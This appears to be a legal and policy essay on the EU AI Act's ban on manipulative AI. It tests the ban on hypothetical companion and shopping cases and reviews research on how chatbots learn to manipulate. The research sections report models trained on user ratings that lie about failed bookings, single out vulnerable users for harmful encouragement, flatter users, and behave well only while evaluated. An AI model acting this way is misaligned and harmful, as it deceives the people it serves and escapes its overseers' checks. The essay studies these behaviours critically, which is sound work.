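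In at least one example, the Commission also weighs harm against benefits. A therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, and they experience discomfort and stress as they quit. The Commission sees no significant harm because the discomfort is unavoidable and the long-term health benefits outweigh it. The coach in case B, who frightens a smoker at his own request, would pass the test for the same reason.

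The wording of the ban ties the harm to a change in behaviour. If an AI companion's message deeply upsets a user but does not change what she does, the message seems to fall outside Article 5(1)(a). This is a serious limitation for a rule meant to cover psychological harm, since cruelty can hurt people without changing what they do.

Although the rule is a ban and not a duty of care, whether harm is "reasonably likely" depends partly on what the provider could have foreseen and what it did to prevent the harm. The Commission recommends clear disclosures, user controls, compliance with other laws and good industry practice. A provider is not responsible for harm caused by outside events it could not foresee, such as depression after a personal crisis that the system has no information about. Providers of AI companions will find this argument harder to use than most, because their customers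 tell the software about such crises and the software stores what they say.

### Lawful persuasion

The European Commission sets manipulation against "lawful persuasion", which the ban leaves alone. Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Several signs suggest that a system is persuading people lawfully:

- It is open about its objectives and how it works.
- It gives relevant and accurate information and helps people to evaluate it.
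- It serves the interests of both sides, where a manipulator often gains at the other person's expense.
- People know about the attempt to influence them and can freely agree to it or decline.
- It complies with other laws, such as those on data protection.

The Commission compares two uses of software that recognises emotions. It considers it persuasion when a company analyses customers' emotions with their knowledge to give them better support, but manipulation when a company secretly works out when someone is most likely to buy and then offers more expensive products. The comparison is clear because the two companies differ on nearly every sign that distinguishes persuasion from manipulation.

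Many real cases show some of these signs but not others. An advertisement can be open while serving only the seller, and under recital 29, advertising and other common, legitimate commercial practices are not manipulative in themselves. Complying with other laws is also weak evidence about a chatbot's influence, because a companion chatbot can handle personal data correctly and still use guilt to stop people leaving. The signs are most useful together, as a description of an honest recommendation, but they help much less when two of them conflict. Consent raises separate questions, including about the exception for medical treatment.

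### Cases A and C

Case A meets the opening conditions fairly easily. The companion is on the market, and its plea uses guilt to keep the user online. The plea is arguably also deceptive, because on the ordinary view software cannot be lonely, although this user knows she is talking to software.

Material distortion is more doubtful. The user understands her options, and an average user could close the app after one sad message. A regulator would have a better argument if the companion used what she had confided over months to find words that she in particular could not resist. She may well stay longer than she otherwise would have, which would satisfy the requirement that the person make a different decision.

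The case then fails on harm, because losing a few minutes' sleep is no worse than the temporary discomfort that the European Commission excludes. Repetition could change this if the companion pleads every night for a year and some users come to depend on it, sleep badly and withdraw from their friends. The Commission counts cumulative effects. It lists insomnia as a harm and gives the example of a companion app whose emotional cues make users dependent and potentially suicidal. It also describes a companion that falls outside the ban because its human-like design makes it more engaging but is not reasonably likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. To decide whether the ban covers a real product, a regulator would need evidence of how it affects its users.

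Case C fits the earlier conditions better. The assistant told the shopper nothing false, but the Court of Justice has held in consumer law that accurate information can mislead if a business presents it in a distorting way. The provider hid its commission and the breakdown rate, so the shopper lacked facts she needed for an informed decision. If she would have chosen another model had she known those facts, her choice also counts as a decision she would not otherwise have taken. "Misdirection" fits less well, because the assistant left out the breakdown rate rather than distracting her from it.

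The harm is an unreliable dishwasher, which for most households means a repair bill. Each loss is small, and the number of other shoppers who received the same advice probably cannot make up for that. Both cases therefore fail the test because neither involves significant harm, even though case C more clearly impairs an informed decision. If the assistant had used the same method to sell a ruinous investment instead of a dishwasher, the practice would probably be prohibited.

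### Age, disability and social or economic situation

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and materially distort behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Bundesnetzagentur repeats the list of subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques for this provision, but the provision itself does not require them. It also omits the requirement that the system appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission explains that people with these vulnerabilities may already be less able to make one.

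Age covers both children under 18 and older people. One of the Commission's examples is a toy that rewards a child for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. Another is a game that analyses each child's behaviour and uses unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. Disability includes long-term physical, mental, intellectual and sensory impairments. A therapeutic chatbot would exploit a disability if it took advantage of a user's limited intellectual capacities to sell them expensive medical products.

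The social and economic category includes extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority. It can also include temporary circumstances such as unemployment, heavy debt or migration status. The Commission excludes loneliness, which it regards as something anyone may experience rather than a specific social or economic situation. A lonely adult who uses a companion app therefore has to rely on Article 5(1)(a), which has additional conditions. This is an odd result for a provision about exploiting vulnerabilities, because loneliness is the vulnerability that companion apps are best placed to exploit.

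If the user in case A were 14, a regulator could use Article 5(1)(b) instead. The Commission gives the example of a system that simulates human emotions and encourages unhealthy attachment in children, which can hamper their social development. It recommends caution where the evidence is uncertain, because a risk acceptable for adults may be unacceptable for a child. The regulator would still have to show that significant harm was reasonably likely, so a single plea at bedtime would probably remain lawful.

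### Lower thresholds in other EU laws

Manipulation that Article 5 does not prohibit can still break another law. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. It does not require significant harm. Leaving out material information or hiding a commercial purpose can count as misleading, so case C is a fairly ordinary breach. The directive covers only dealings between businesses and consumers, whereas the AI Act also protects people in other settings, such as politics.

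Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits interface designs that deceive or manipulate users, again without a threshold of significant harm. It binds only online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, which publish their users' content, so it will usually not cover a private conversation between one person and an AI companion. It also excludes practices that the directive or data protection law already covers. In a policy brief on the planned consumer law, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) judge the Act's scope and enforcement insufficient to prevent harmful design.

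Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act uses nearly the same words as Article 25 but would apply to every trader with an online interface, not only to platforms, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains. An annex would list designs that are unfair in all circumstances, and the Commission could extend the list without a new law. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten manipulative online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported two days before the proposal was published that a leaked draft listed ten such designs. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for the most serious cross-border infringements.

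Two further changes would help in case A. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that the proposal expressly treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. The user who stays online for ten more minutes would therefore have made one, although she bought nothing. The proposal also recognises that personal circumstances can make people vulnerable, but the misfortune or circumstance must be grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. A recent bereavement might qualify, and perhaps severe loneliness. It is uncertain whether a sentence in a chatbot's reply belongs to the design or operation of an "interface". Legislators drafted this language with buttons and menus in mind, but in a chatbot the conversation serves many of the purposes that buttons serve elsewhere.

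| Rule | Whom it binds | Significant harm needed? | Case A | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Yes | Only if serious harm to some users is reasonably likely | No |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Businesses dealing with consumers | No | Arguable | Yes |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms | No | Probably not | Probably not |
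| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | Traders with an online interface | No | Probably, if the reply counts as part of the interface | Probably, on the same condition |

### Fines and enforcement

Breaking the Article 5 ban carries the AI Act's highest fines. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies. An AI companion start-up with a turnover of €2 million would face a fine of at most €140,000.

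National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, enforce the ban. They can act on their own initiative or on a complaint, which need not come from a victim. If a case crosses borders, the authority must inform the Commission, which can decide whether the practice is prohibited. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities, six months after the ban began to apply, so a country could have had no authority to enforce it during that time.

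It is unclear whether any authority has yet enforced the ban on manipulation. The Commission's guidelines date from the ban's first days and rely on hypothetical examples. The German regulator's later overview does too, and it mentions no decided case about manipulation, though there may have been an investigation or decision elsewhere. Providers still have to rely largely on non-binding guidance to judge what is prohibited.

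### Whether the threshold is too high

The European Commission says manipulative systems fall outside the ban if they are not reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Critics can object that this leaves most everyday manipulation lawful under Article 5, and that the threshold fits badly with the ban's purpose. The Commission says the ban protects people's autonomy, but a regulator must show more than a loss of autonomy. There must also be actual or likely injury, illness, substantial financial loss or something comparable. In Akbulut and colleagues' terms, the ban requires outcome harm as well as process harm.

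*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a study by the consumer organisation BEUC with SciencesPo's law clinic, draws on practical tests of Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI. It finds that Article 5 has limited application to AI companions, partly because it is uncertain which of their practices count as manipulative or deceptive. A regulator would therefore have to establish that a practice meets either description before considering whether it causes harm.

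Defenders of the threshold reply that the law should reserve a total ban for serious cases. The Commission says authorities should interpret Article 5 narrowly, because violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines. Without the harm requirement, a provider could face a fine of 7% of turnover over one slanted recommendation, and companies might remove useful features to be safe. Other laws can address lesser manipulation with lighter penalties.

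This reply is convincing for case C, which consumer law already covers. It is less convincing for case A, where the Digital Services Act probably does not apply, the current directive offers only an arguable claim and Article 10 is still a proposal. Albert and colleagues argue that manipulative design follows predictably from business models that depend on engagement. If they are right, cases that fall between these laws will be common.

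Not every total ban needs a harm threshold. Article 5 also forbids AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and it requires no proof of harm. Legislators could omit that requirement because the practice is easy to describe, and an employer either uses such a system on its staff or does not. Manipulation is harder to describe clearly, so the harm requirement has to exclude the trivial cases that a more precise definition would have ruled out. To lower the threshold, legislators would first have to name specific practices, such as using what someone has confided about their loneliness to stop them logging off.

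## Manipulation that nobody intended

In case A, the provider chose the pleading farewell because it made sessions longer. But a companion can also start to plead because of how its developer trained or optimised it, without anyone intending it to. This is side-effect manipulation, and it is awkward for a legal ban because no employee wrote the plea and perhaps none has ever read it.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) describes two ways manipulation can arise without anyone intending it. Language models learn from internet text, in which people often manipulate each other, so they learn to write guilt trips. Developers also optimise systems for approval, clicks or viewing time, and a system can get more of these by manipulating users. Such optimisation might lead a chatbot that has learned to write guilt trips to use them regularly.

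### The incentive to change the user

Suppose a companion earns a reward each day, such as the number of sessions a user starts. The reward depends on the companion's replies and on the user's state, which covers anything about the user that affects how they respond, including mood, habits and attachment. Some replies change that state. If the developer selects for the highest expected reward over a period of time, a reply that may change the user is worth using when

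*p* × (*V*₁ − *V*₀) > *c*

Here *p* is the probability that the reply changes the user, *V*₁ and *V*₀ are the total future rewards expected from a changed and an unchanged user, and *c* is the immediate reward lost by giving that reply. The condition does not depend on whether the change is good for the user. A tutoring app that gets a teenager interested in chemistry can meet it, and so can a companion app that leaves her unable to end a conversation.

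In an invented example, an AI companion can answer a goodbye with an honest reply or a pleading one. The honest reply keeps the user at one session a day. The pleading reply irritates some people and yields only 0.9 sessions that day, but it has a 10% chance each day of making the user attached. Attached users return three times a day from the next day on. With pleading, the expected number of sessions on day *t* is therefore 3 − 2.1 × 0.9^(*t*−1).

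| Period | Total sessions, honest replies | Expected total, pleading replies | Chance that the user is attached by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 2 days | 2 | 2.01 | 19% |
| 7 days | 7 | 10.0 | 52% |
| 30 days | 30 | 69.9 | 96% |

Honesty produces more sessions over one day, but pleading produces more than twice as many over 30 days. Each plea loses 0.1 sessions but gives a 10% chance of two extra sessions on every later day, so a plea on any day except the last increases the expected total. A user who leaves for good removes one session a day, while an attached user adds two, so pleading would stop increasing the total only if it irritated users so much that each plea drove away about 20% of those who heard it.

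A chatbot trained on ratings of single replies is not optimized for what users do next month. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) notes that current training methods reward short-term outcomes. But the provider can still select for long-term use. If it releases several versions of a companion chatbot and keeps the one with the most sessions after 30 days, it will keep the one that pleads with users when they say goodbye, even if nobody at the company reads those conversations.

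### Training on users' approval

A short horizon doesn't remove the problem either, because a reply can influence the rating it receives. Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Providers like such ratings because they cost nothing, arrive continuously and track customer satisfaction.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Language models played the users, and in most settings this was the same Llama model in its original form. In each round, the latest version of the chatbot held conversations, the simulated users rated them, and the researchers trained the chatbot towards the replies that users liked and away from those they disliked. The conversations lasted only one or two turns and started from about 128,000 openings, spread over four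 settings.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage them and leave out the consequences |
| Booking help | Hearing that a booking had worked, when the booking tool had failed out of their sight | To lie about the booking, or to talk them out of the trip |
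| Advice on a risky choice, such as trying smoking | Replies later in the conversation, if they had gone ahead and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more of them went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Before this training, the model had behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. When one version of the booking assistant couldn't book a flight, it asked the user whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

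The researchers first assumed that every user in the therapy setting would reward encouragement. This is unrealistic, since many people who seek help value being told a hard truth. The researchers therefore mixed two kinds of user, whose background descriptions hinted either that they were gullible and over-reliant on the chatbot or that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from these hints and encourage them, while it gave the others proper advice. Treating the other 98% well did not reduce the chatbot's reward, because it could give each person a different reply.

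Targeting of this kind is easy to miss. A reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. An authority applying Article 5 could also miss the targeting by considering only the average user, who would have received good advice.

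The researchers tried two remedies, with limited success. Mixing ordinary safety training into the process did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but the chatbot sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

Because the users were simulated, the study shows how training changes a chatbot but not how real people respond to it. The researchers also call the advice setting unrealistic. However, their argument requires only that a small minority of real users reward bad replies, and it is hard to believe that none do. They attribute the problem to imperfect feedback rather than to their particular training method, so they expect more powerful methods to make the manipulation more effective.

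### Sycophancy

The therapy and political settings produced an extreme form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Ordinary training on human ratings also encourages sycophancy, according to research cited in *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025), a legal analysis of errors in AI output.

*Alignment Tampering*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, identifies two weaknesses in the procedure. The model writes the replies that raters compare, so it influences its own training data. And each comparison records which reply the rater preferred but not why. If a model's biased replies are also its best written, raters may choose them for the writing, and training will also reinforce the bias. Flattery could spread in the same way.

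Li and colleagues argue that flattery gradually weakens people's ability to assess what a chatbot tells them. They think greater accuracy would not solve this, because a chatbot can mislead by choosing which true statements to make, as the assistant in case C does. Their account of the effect on users is plausible, but they offer no experiment that measures it.

Sycophancy is also hard for the provider to notice, because people who enjoy being flattered give good ratings. A company that monitors satisfaction will see its scores improve. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the simulated users' ratings rose as the replies became more harmful.

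### Defining a system's intent by its incentives

Many definitions of manipulation refer to what the influencer is trying to do. For example, on Noggle's account, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs or emotions fall short of an ideal. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that an account based on trickery will therefore miss manipulation that emerges from a system's automated behaviour, even when it looks the same as human manipulation.

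Carroll and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a system as manipulative if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. The words "as though" leave open whether software has a mind. The test depends on which behaviour the training rewarded and whether the system behaves that way.

An investigator could apply this idea to the companion in the 30-day example by checking whether it pleads more with users who are likely to become attached, and whether the pleading stops if the developer retrains it with a reward that ignores session counts. If both are true, the reward from attachment explains the pleading better than chance does.

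Asking the system for its reasons is less reliable. Williams and colleagues let their trained models reason in a hidden space before replying. Some of this reasoning was consistent with a deliberate strategy, but most of it justified whatever the training had rewarded. A regulator searching it for a plan to manipulate might find only sincere-sounding arguments for giving bad advice.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) also looks for intent in the designers. Someone who designs a social media algorithm may directly intend to show people interesting content and indirectly intend to draw their attention away from other activities. Some users may then become isolated, which the designer never wanted but could have foreseen. The paper would treat even this outcome as intended, by the standard that civil courts use for negligence.

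*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) objects to looking for a system's intent at all, because doing so could shift responsibility from people to software. It proposes that enforcers ask what outputs a configuration produced and which people configured it. That is a sensible way to decide who should answer for the result, but an enforcer would still need something like the incentive test to know whether the outputs were an accident or a product of the training.

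### Preferences that the user later endorses

Suppose the pleading works, and six months later the user in case A prefers evenings with her companion to evenings with her friends and says she is glad of it. The companion has changed what she wants, so it is unclear whose preferences should decide whether the change was bad.

The user would have objected to the change under her earlier preferences, but these are a poor standard because people often come to value things they once cared nothing about. Nobody thinks that a man who used to find opera boring has a complaint against the friend who taught him to love it. The user would approve of the change under her present preferences, but that standard is even worse, because any sufficiently powerful influence would pass it. A system rewarded for user satisfaction even has an incentive to make users easier to satisfy.

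A better question may be how the change came about. The friend played recordings, explained what to listen for and left the man free to stay bored, whereas the companion used guilt. An investigator could explain to the user how training produced the pleas and ask whether she still endorses her attachment. If she were appalled, that would be good evidence against the attachment. If she were not, her answer would prove less, because the pleas have already changed her.

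The investigator could also compare her with similar users who received honest farewells. The comparison would show what the companion changed but not whether the change was for the worse. To judge that, a regulator would need some view of what is good for people, such as sleep and friendship, and have to apply it even though the user says otherwise.

Article 5 largely avoids this problem by referring to behaviour and decisions, but the problem returns in the requirement that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The user would have stayed without tonight's plea, because by now she wants to, but she probably would not have stayed without the six months of pleading, so the result depends on which of these an authority considers.

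*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) proposed that the ban should cover the manipulation of preferences as well as behaviour. The final text refers only to behaviour, although the European Commission mentions effects on people's values and opinions when it explains subliminal techniques. The Future of Privacy Forum considers this criterion highly subjective.

### The dispute over "purposefully"

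The phrase "purposefully manipulative" in Article 5(1)(a) suggests that the manipulation must be intended, but the article also covers techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so an unintended effect may be enough. Commentators who disagree about intent are sometimes discussing different intentions, because a provider might intend to use a manipulative technique, to distort people's behaviour or to harm them.

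In the most demanding reading, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs interprets the Commission's guidelines on its blog, Privacy World, as requiring the provider or deployer to intend significant harm. This is hard to defend because, under both recital 29 and the guidelines themselves, intent to cause significant harm is unnecessary as long as the harm results from the manipulative practice.

Li and colleagues think that "purposefully" requires proof of a manipulative purpose. They conclude that sycophancy and other emergent manipulation will very probably escape the ban, and they criticize the Act for this. Their reading has some merit. Courts usually assume that each word in a law has a function, and the Act's highest fines would be an odd penalty for unintended manipulation. The words "or the effect" would still matter, because a provider could deliberately choose a manipulative technique without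 aiming at the particular distortion that followed.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* takes a middle position, interpreting intention in the Act as reasonable foreseeability. The harm must result from the manipulation, and the provider must have been able to foresee it. The paper relies on a recital in the Parliament's 2023 draft, but the statement that harm need not be intended survives in recital 29 of the final Act. The paper still considers "purposefully" an exceptionally high bar.

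The paper tests this reading on the case of a Belgian man who died by suicide in 2023, before the Act existed, after six weeks of intense conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. His widow says he would still be alive without those conversations. The company wanted to make a friendly, engaging chatbot and, indirectly, to hold users' attention, and a user's death did not serve that aim. The ban would hardly cover such a case if it requires a manipulative purpose, but it might if foreseeable harm is enough. The publicity around this death makes similar harms easier to foresee. An authority would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the death, which would be difficult because the man was already in despair.

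The European Commission, by contrast, does not require any human to have intended the manipulation, because its phrase "objectively aim" refers to the purpose of the technique rather than anyone's state of mind. Its examples are the two routes Carroll and colleagues describe. A system may learn manipulation from its training data, or because manipulation can "game" training on human feedback.

The Act defines AI systems as having explicit or implicit objectives, and the Commission accepts that a system may pursue the objective of distorting behaviour even if nobody programmed it to. This is close to defining a system's intent by its incentives.

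The law firm DLA Piper (2025) and the Future of Privacy Forum read the guidelines in the same way. The Forum adds that the Commission's original proposal covered only systems intended to modify behaviour, and that the legislators later added the words on effect. This history and recital 29 both support the Commission's reading, but they leave it unclear what "purposefully" adds. Lasser-Chere and colleagues object that the word applies mens rea, the guilty mind of criminal law, to a statistical process, and they would replace it with an analysis of what the outputs do. Until the Court of Justice rules on the question, neither providers nor regulators can be sure whether a lack of intent protects a provider.

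A regulator could often avoid the dispute over "purposefully". The Commission describes deceptive techniques as having the objective or the effect of deceiving people. On this reading, an assistant that learned to report imaginary bookings could count as deceptive without any purpose to deceive, although the grammar of Article 5 also allows "purposefully" to apply to deception. Article 5(1)(b), which covers people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation, does not contain the word. The dispute therefore matters most for adults outside those groups whose AI companion manipulates them without telling them anything false.

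### Incidental effects and precautions

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a system whose manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental" does not count as deploying purposefully manipulative techniques, as long as the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. A provider that ignores a known risk of serious harm cannot rely on this exception.

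The guidelines do not explain how to tell incidental manipulation from learned manipulation, and the difference is not obvious because everything a chatbot writes depends on its training. One possible test is whether the system had an incentive to manipulate. If a companion chatbot produces a guilt trip in one farewell out of a thousand, and training never rewarded it, the guilt trip is plausibly incidental. It is not incidental if guilt trips become more common from one version to the next because they bring users back. This test is narrower than the Commission's approach, which also covers techniques that a system picks up from manipulative training data, even if no reward reinforces them.

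The appropriate precautions are also uncertain. Williams and colleagues found that safety training could raise test scores while leaving most of the harmful behaviour in place, so adding safety training and passing the standard tests may not be enough. The Commission expects providers to follow the state of the art, and these results have been public since 2024, so a company that trains on thumbs-up ratings would struggle to argue that such behaviour was unforeseeable.

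A provider would have a better defence if it had tested for targeting, for instance by running the same conversations with simulated users who seem dependent on the chatbot and with others who do not, and comparing the replies. Even this test would fail if the system could detect that it was being tested. The Commission gives the example of a system that recognises an evaluation, behaves well until it ends and then resumes the unwanted behaviour. It classes this as a deceptive technique, which the ban may cover if significant harm is reasonably likely.

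In the 30-day example, an authority would want to know what the provider measured before it chose the version of the companion that pleaded. If the provider counted sessions but never checked why they had risen, it took no precaution against the pleading and could not easily claim that the pleading was incidental.

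## Measuring manipulation and proving that it changed a decision

An authority applying Article 5 needs evidence of both how often a chatbot uses manipulative techniques and how far those techniques change what people do. The two can differ widely, since a companion app might plead with users every time they say goodbye without persuading any of them to stay, and a single well-timed sentence from another app might change many decisions. Akbulut and colleagues call the frequency of the techniques a model's propensity to manipulate, and their effect on beliefs and behaviour its efficacy.

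### The Google DeepMind experiments

Akbulut and colleagues measured both in Gemini 3 Pro, one of Google's models. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people: 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. In each country, one experiment concerned public policy, one investment and one health. Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on whether the police should use live facial recognition, how to divide a sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two supplements they preferred. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

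- Some read six cards that together favoured one option.
- Some talked to the model, which had hidden instructions to argue for one option without inventing facts or deceiving anyone.
- Some talked to the model when it had the same hidden goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative techniques.

The chats lasted at least five exchanges. Afterwards, participants stated their views again and faced choices that seemed to have real consequences. They could sign a petition, donate part of their bonus to a campaign, stake a bonus on their investment plan, or give up part of it for a trial of the supplement. The researchers had made up the campaigns, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

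To measure the model's propensity to manipulate, the researchers had another language model check every reply in the policy chats for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency and blaming an outside group. This checker found at least one technique in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal, so the goal alone was enough to produce some manipulation. The checker agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples but matched human labels on only 57% of a harder set with many borderline cases. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is probably real, but both figures depend on how the checker classifies borderline replies.

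The table shows efficacy among participants whose initial position was opposite to that of the cards or the model. The percentages are calculated from the study's published counts.

| Share who changed sides | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy experiments, the share of manipulative replies more than tripled when the model was told to manipulate, but there was no statistically detectable difference in how many people changed sides. The instruction also made no statistically detectable difference to how many people changed sides on investments, although it did strengthen more people's existing preferences. In the health experiments, the model told to manipulate changed more minds than the model given only a goal. The frequency of manipulative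 replies therefore did not consistently predict their effect, so a regulator could not infer from the number of guilt trips in transcripts how many decisions they had changed.

The effects on what people did were smaller. About 34% of those who read cards signed the petition, compared with 39% and 40% in the two groups that talked to the model. In the investment task, 52% of card readers staked their bonus, compared with 60% and 62% in the model groups. The model had no detectable effect on donations or on paying for supplements.

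Conversations in which the model appealed to guilt or fear were less likely to end in its favour, while those in which it disparaged another group or cast doubt on other sources of information were more likely to. These are only correlations, since the model may have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting.

Results from one country did not reliably predict results in another. Results in India differed detectably from those in the UK or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, Indian participants were more willing to act even though their beliefs strengthened less.

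The difference between the cards and the model includes the effect of any honest persuasion by the model. Only the difference between the two versions of the model isolates the effect of the instruction to manipulate, and that difference was small in most of these comparisons.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments on persuasion in general, in which 19 models argued with 76,977 people in the UK about 707 political issues. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Later training also had a large effect. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, similar in size but trained differently after the initial stage, differed by 3.5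 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling one model to fabricate information made it less accurate without making it more persuasive. This suggests that the falsehoods were a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds.

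*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it did only as well as debaters who had practised against the AI. These limits also cut the model's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

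Across all the human and AI conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the other side had lied, so that sense gave them little protection against false claims. Honest persuasion usually relies on facts too, but a chatbot that makes 37 claims in a conversation that typically lasts 14 minutes gives most people little practical chance to check them.

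When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A survey long after an election or a purchase could therefore miss an influence that had decided it.

Opinions are also a poor guide to actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models ask 14,779 people to sign real petitions. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, these conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The strategies that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Giving information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, though it still added 16.2 points. Opinions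 shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Since Article 5 concerns decisions, an authority would need to measure what people did as well as what they thought.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports the closest experiment to case C, in which an assistant steers a shopper towards a dishwasher for a hidden commission. Its two studies had 2,012 participants and took place in a realistic online shop. When a chatbot had instructions to promote sponsored products, 61.2% of participants chose one, compared with 26.8% when the chatbot merely listed those products first and 22.4% with ordinary search placement.

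### Patterns in real conversations

These experiments don't show how often people come to harm in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for evidence in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude.

The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. They did not count manipulation itself, so a user who has Claude write every message to a new partner can fall into the last group even if Claude never pressed them to.

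One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of risk. Clio, an analysis tool, then grouped similar conversations and summarized them, so the researchers could study patterns without reading users' messages. More than 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rating of "moderate" would pass unless the human had chosen "none". The screening also discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

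Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily. Most often Claude confirmed what the user already suspected, for example that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. The other two severe risks were rarer. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

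The researchers also looked for signs that a risk had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably minimums, because someone who regrets a decision has no particular reason to return to tell the chatbot.

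In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when users had acted and regretted it, but stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief. Williams and colleagues found a similar pattern with simulated users. Most people who had adopted false beliefs kept believing them, so complaints would not reveal the problem either.

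The share of rated conversations with these risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025. It is unclear how much of the rise came from new models rather than from changes in who used the chatbot or chose to rate it. The study also covers only one company's general-purpose assistant, and the rates for an app designed for romance could be quite different.

### Warning people during the conversation

An interface could point out manipulation as it happens. DISARM, which Smith and colleagues used to reduce belief change by 78%, labels a message as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. The user can open the label to see the words in question, the tactic's name, how it works and the hidden incentive it may serve.

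Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had used a prototype, then refined the design. The prototype showed a running list of every tactic beside the chat, which participants found overwhelming and mostly ignored. They paid more attention to labels on the messages themselves, so the researchers kept the labels and replaced the list with a simpler summary. In the main test, people who saw the disclosures also judged the advice more biased and the chatbot less reliable and less ethical.

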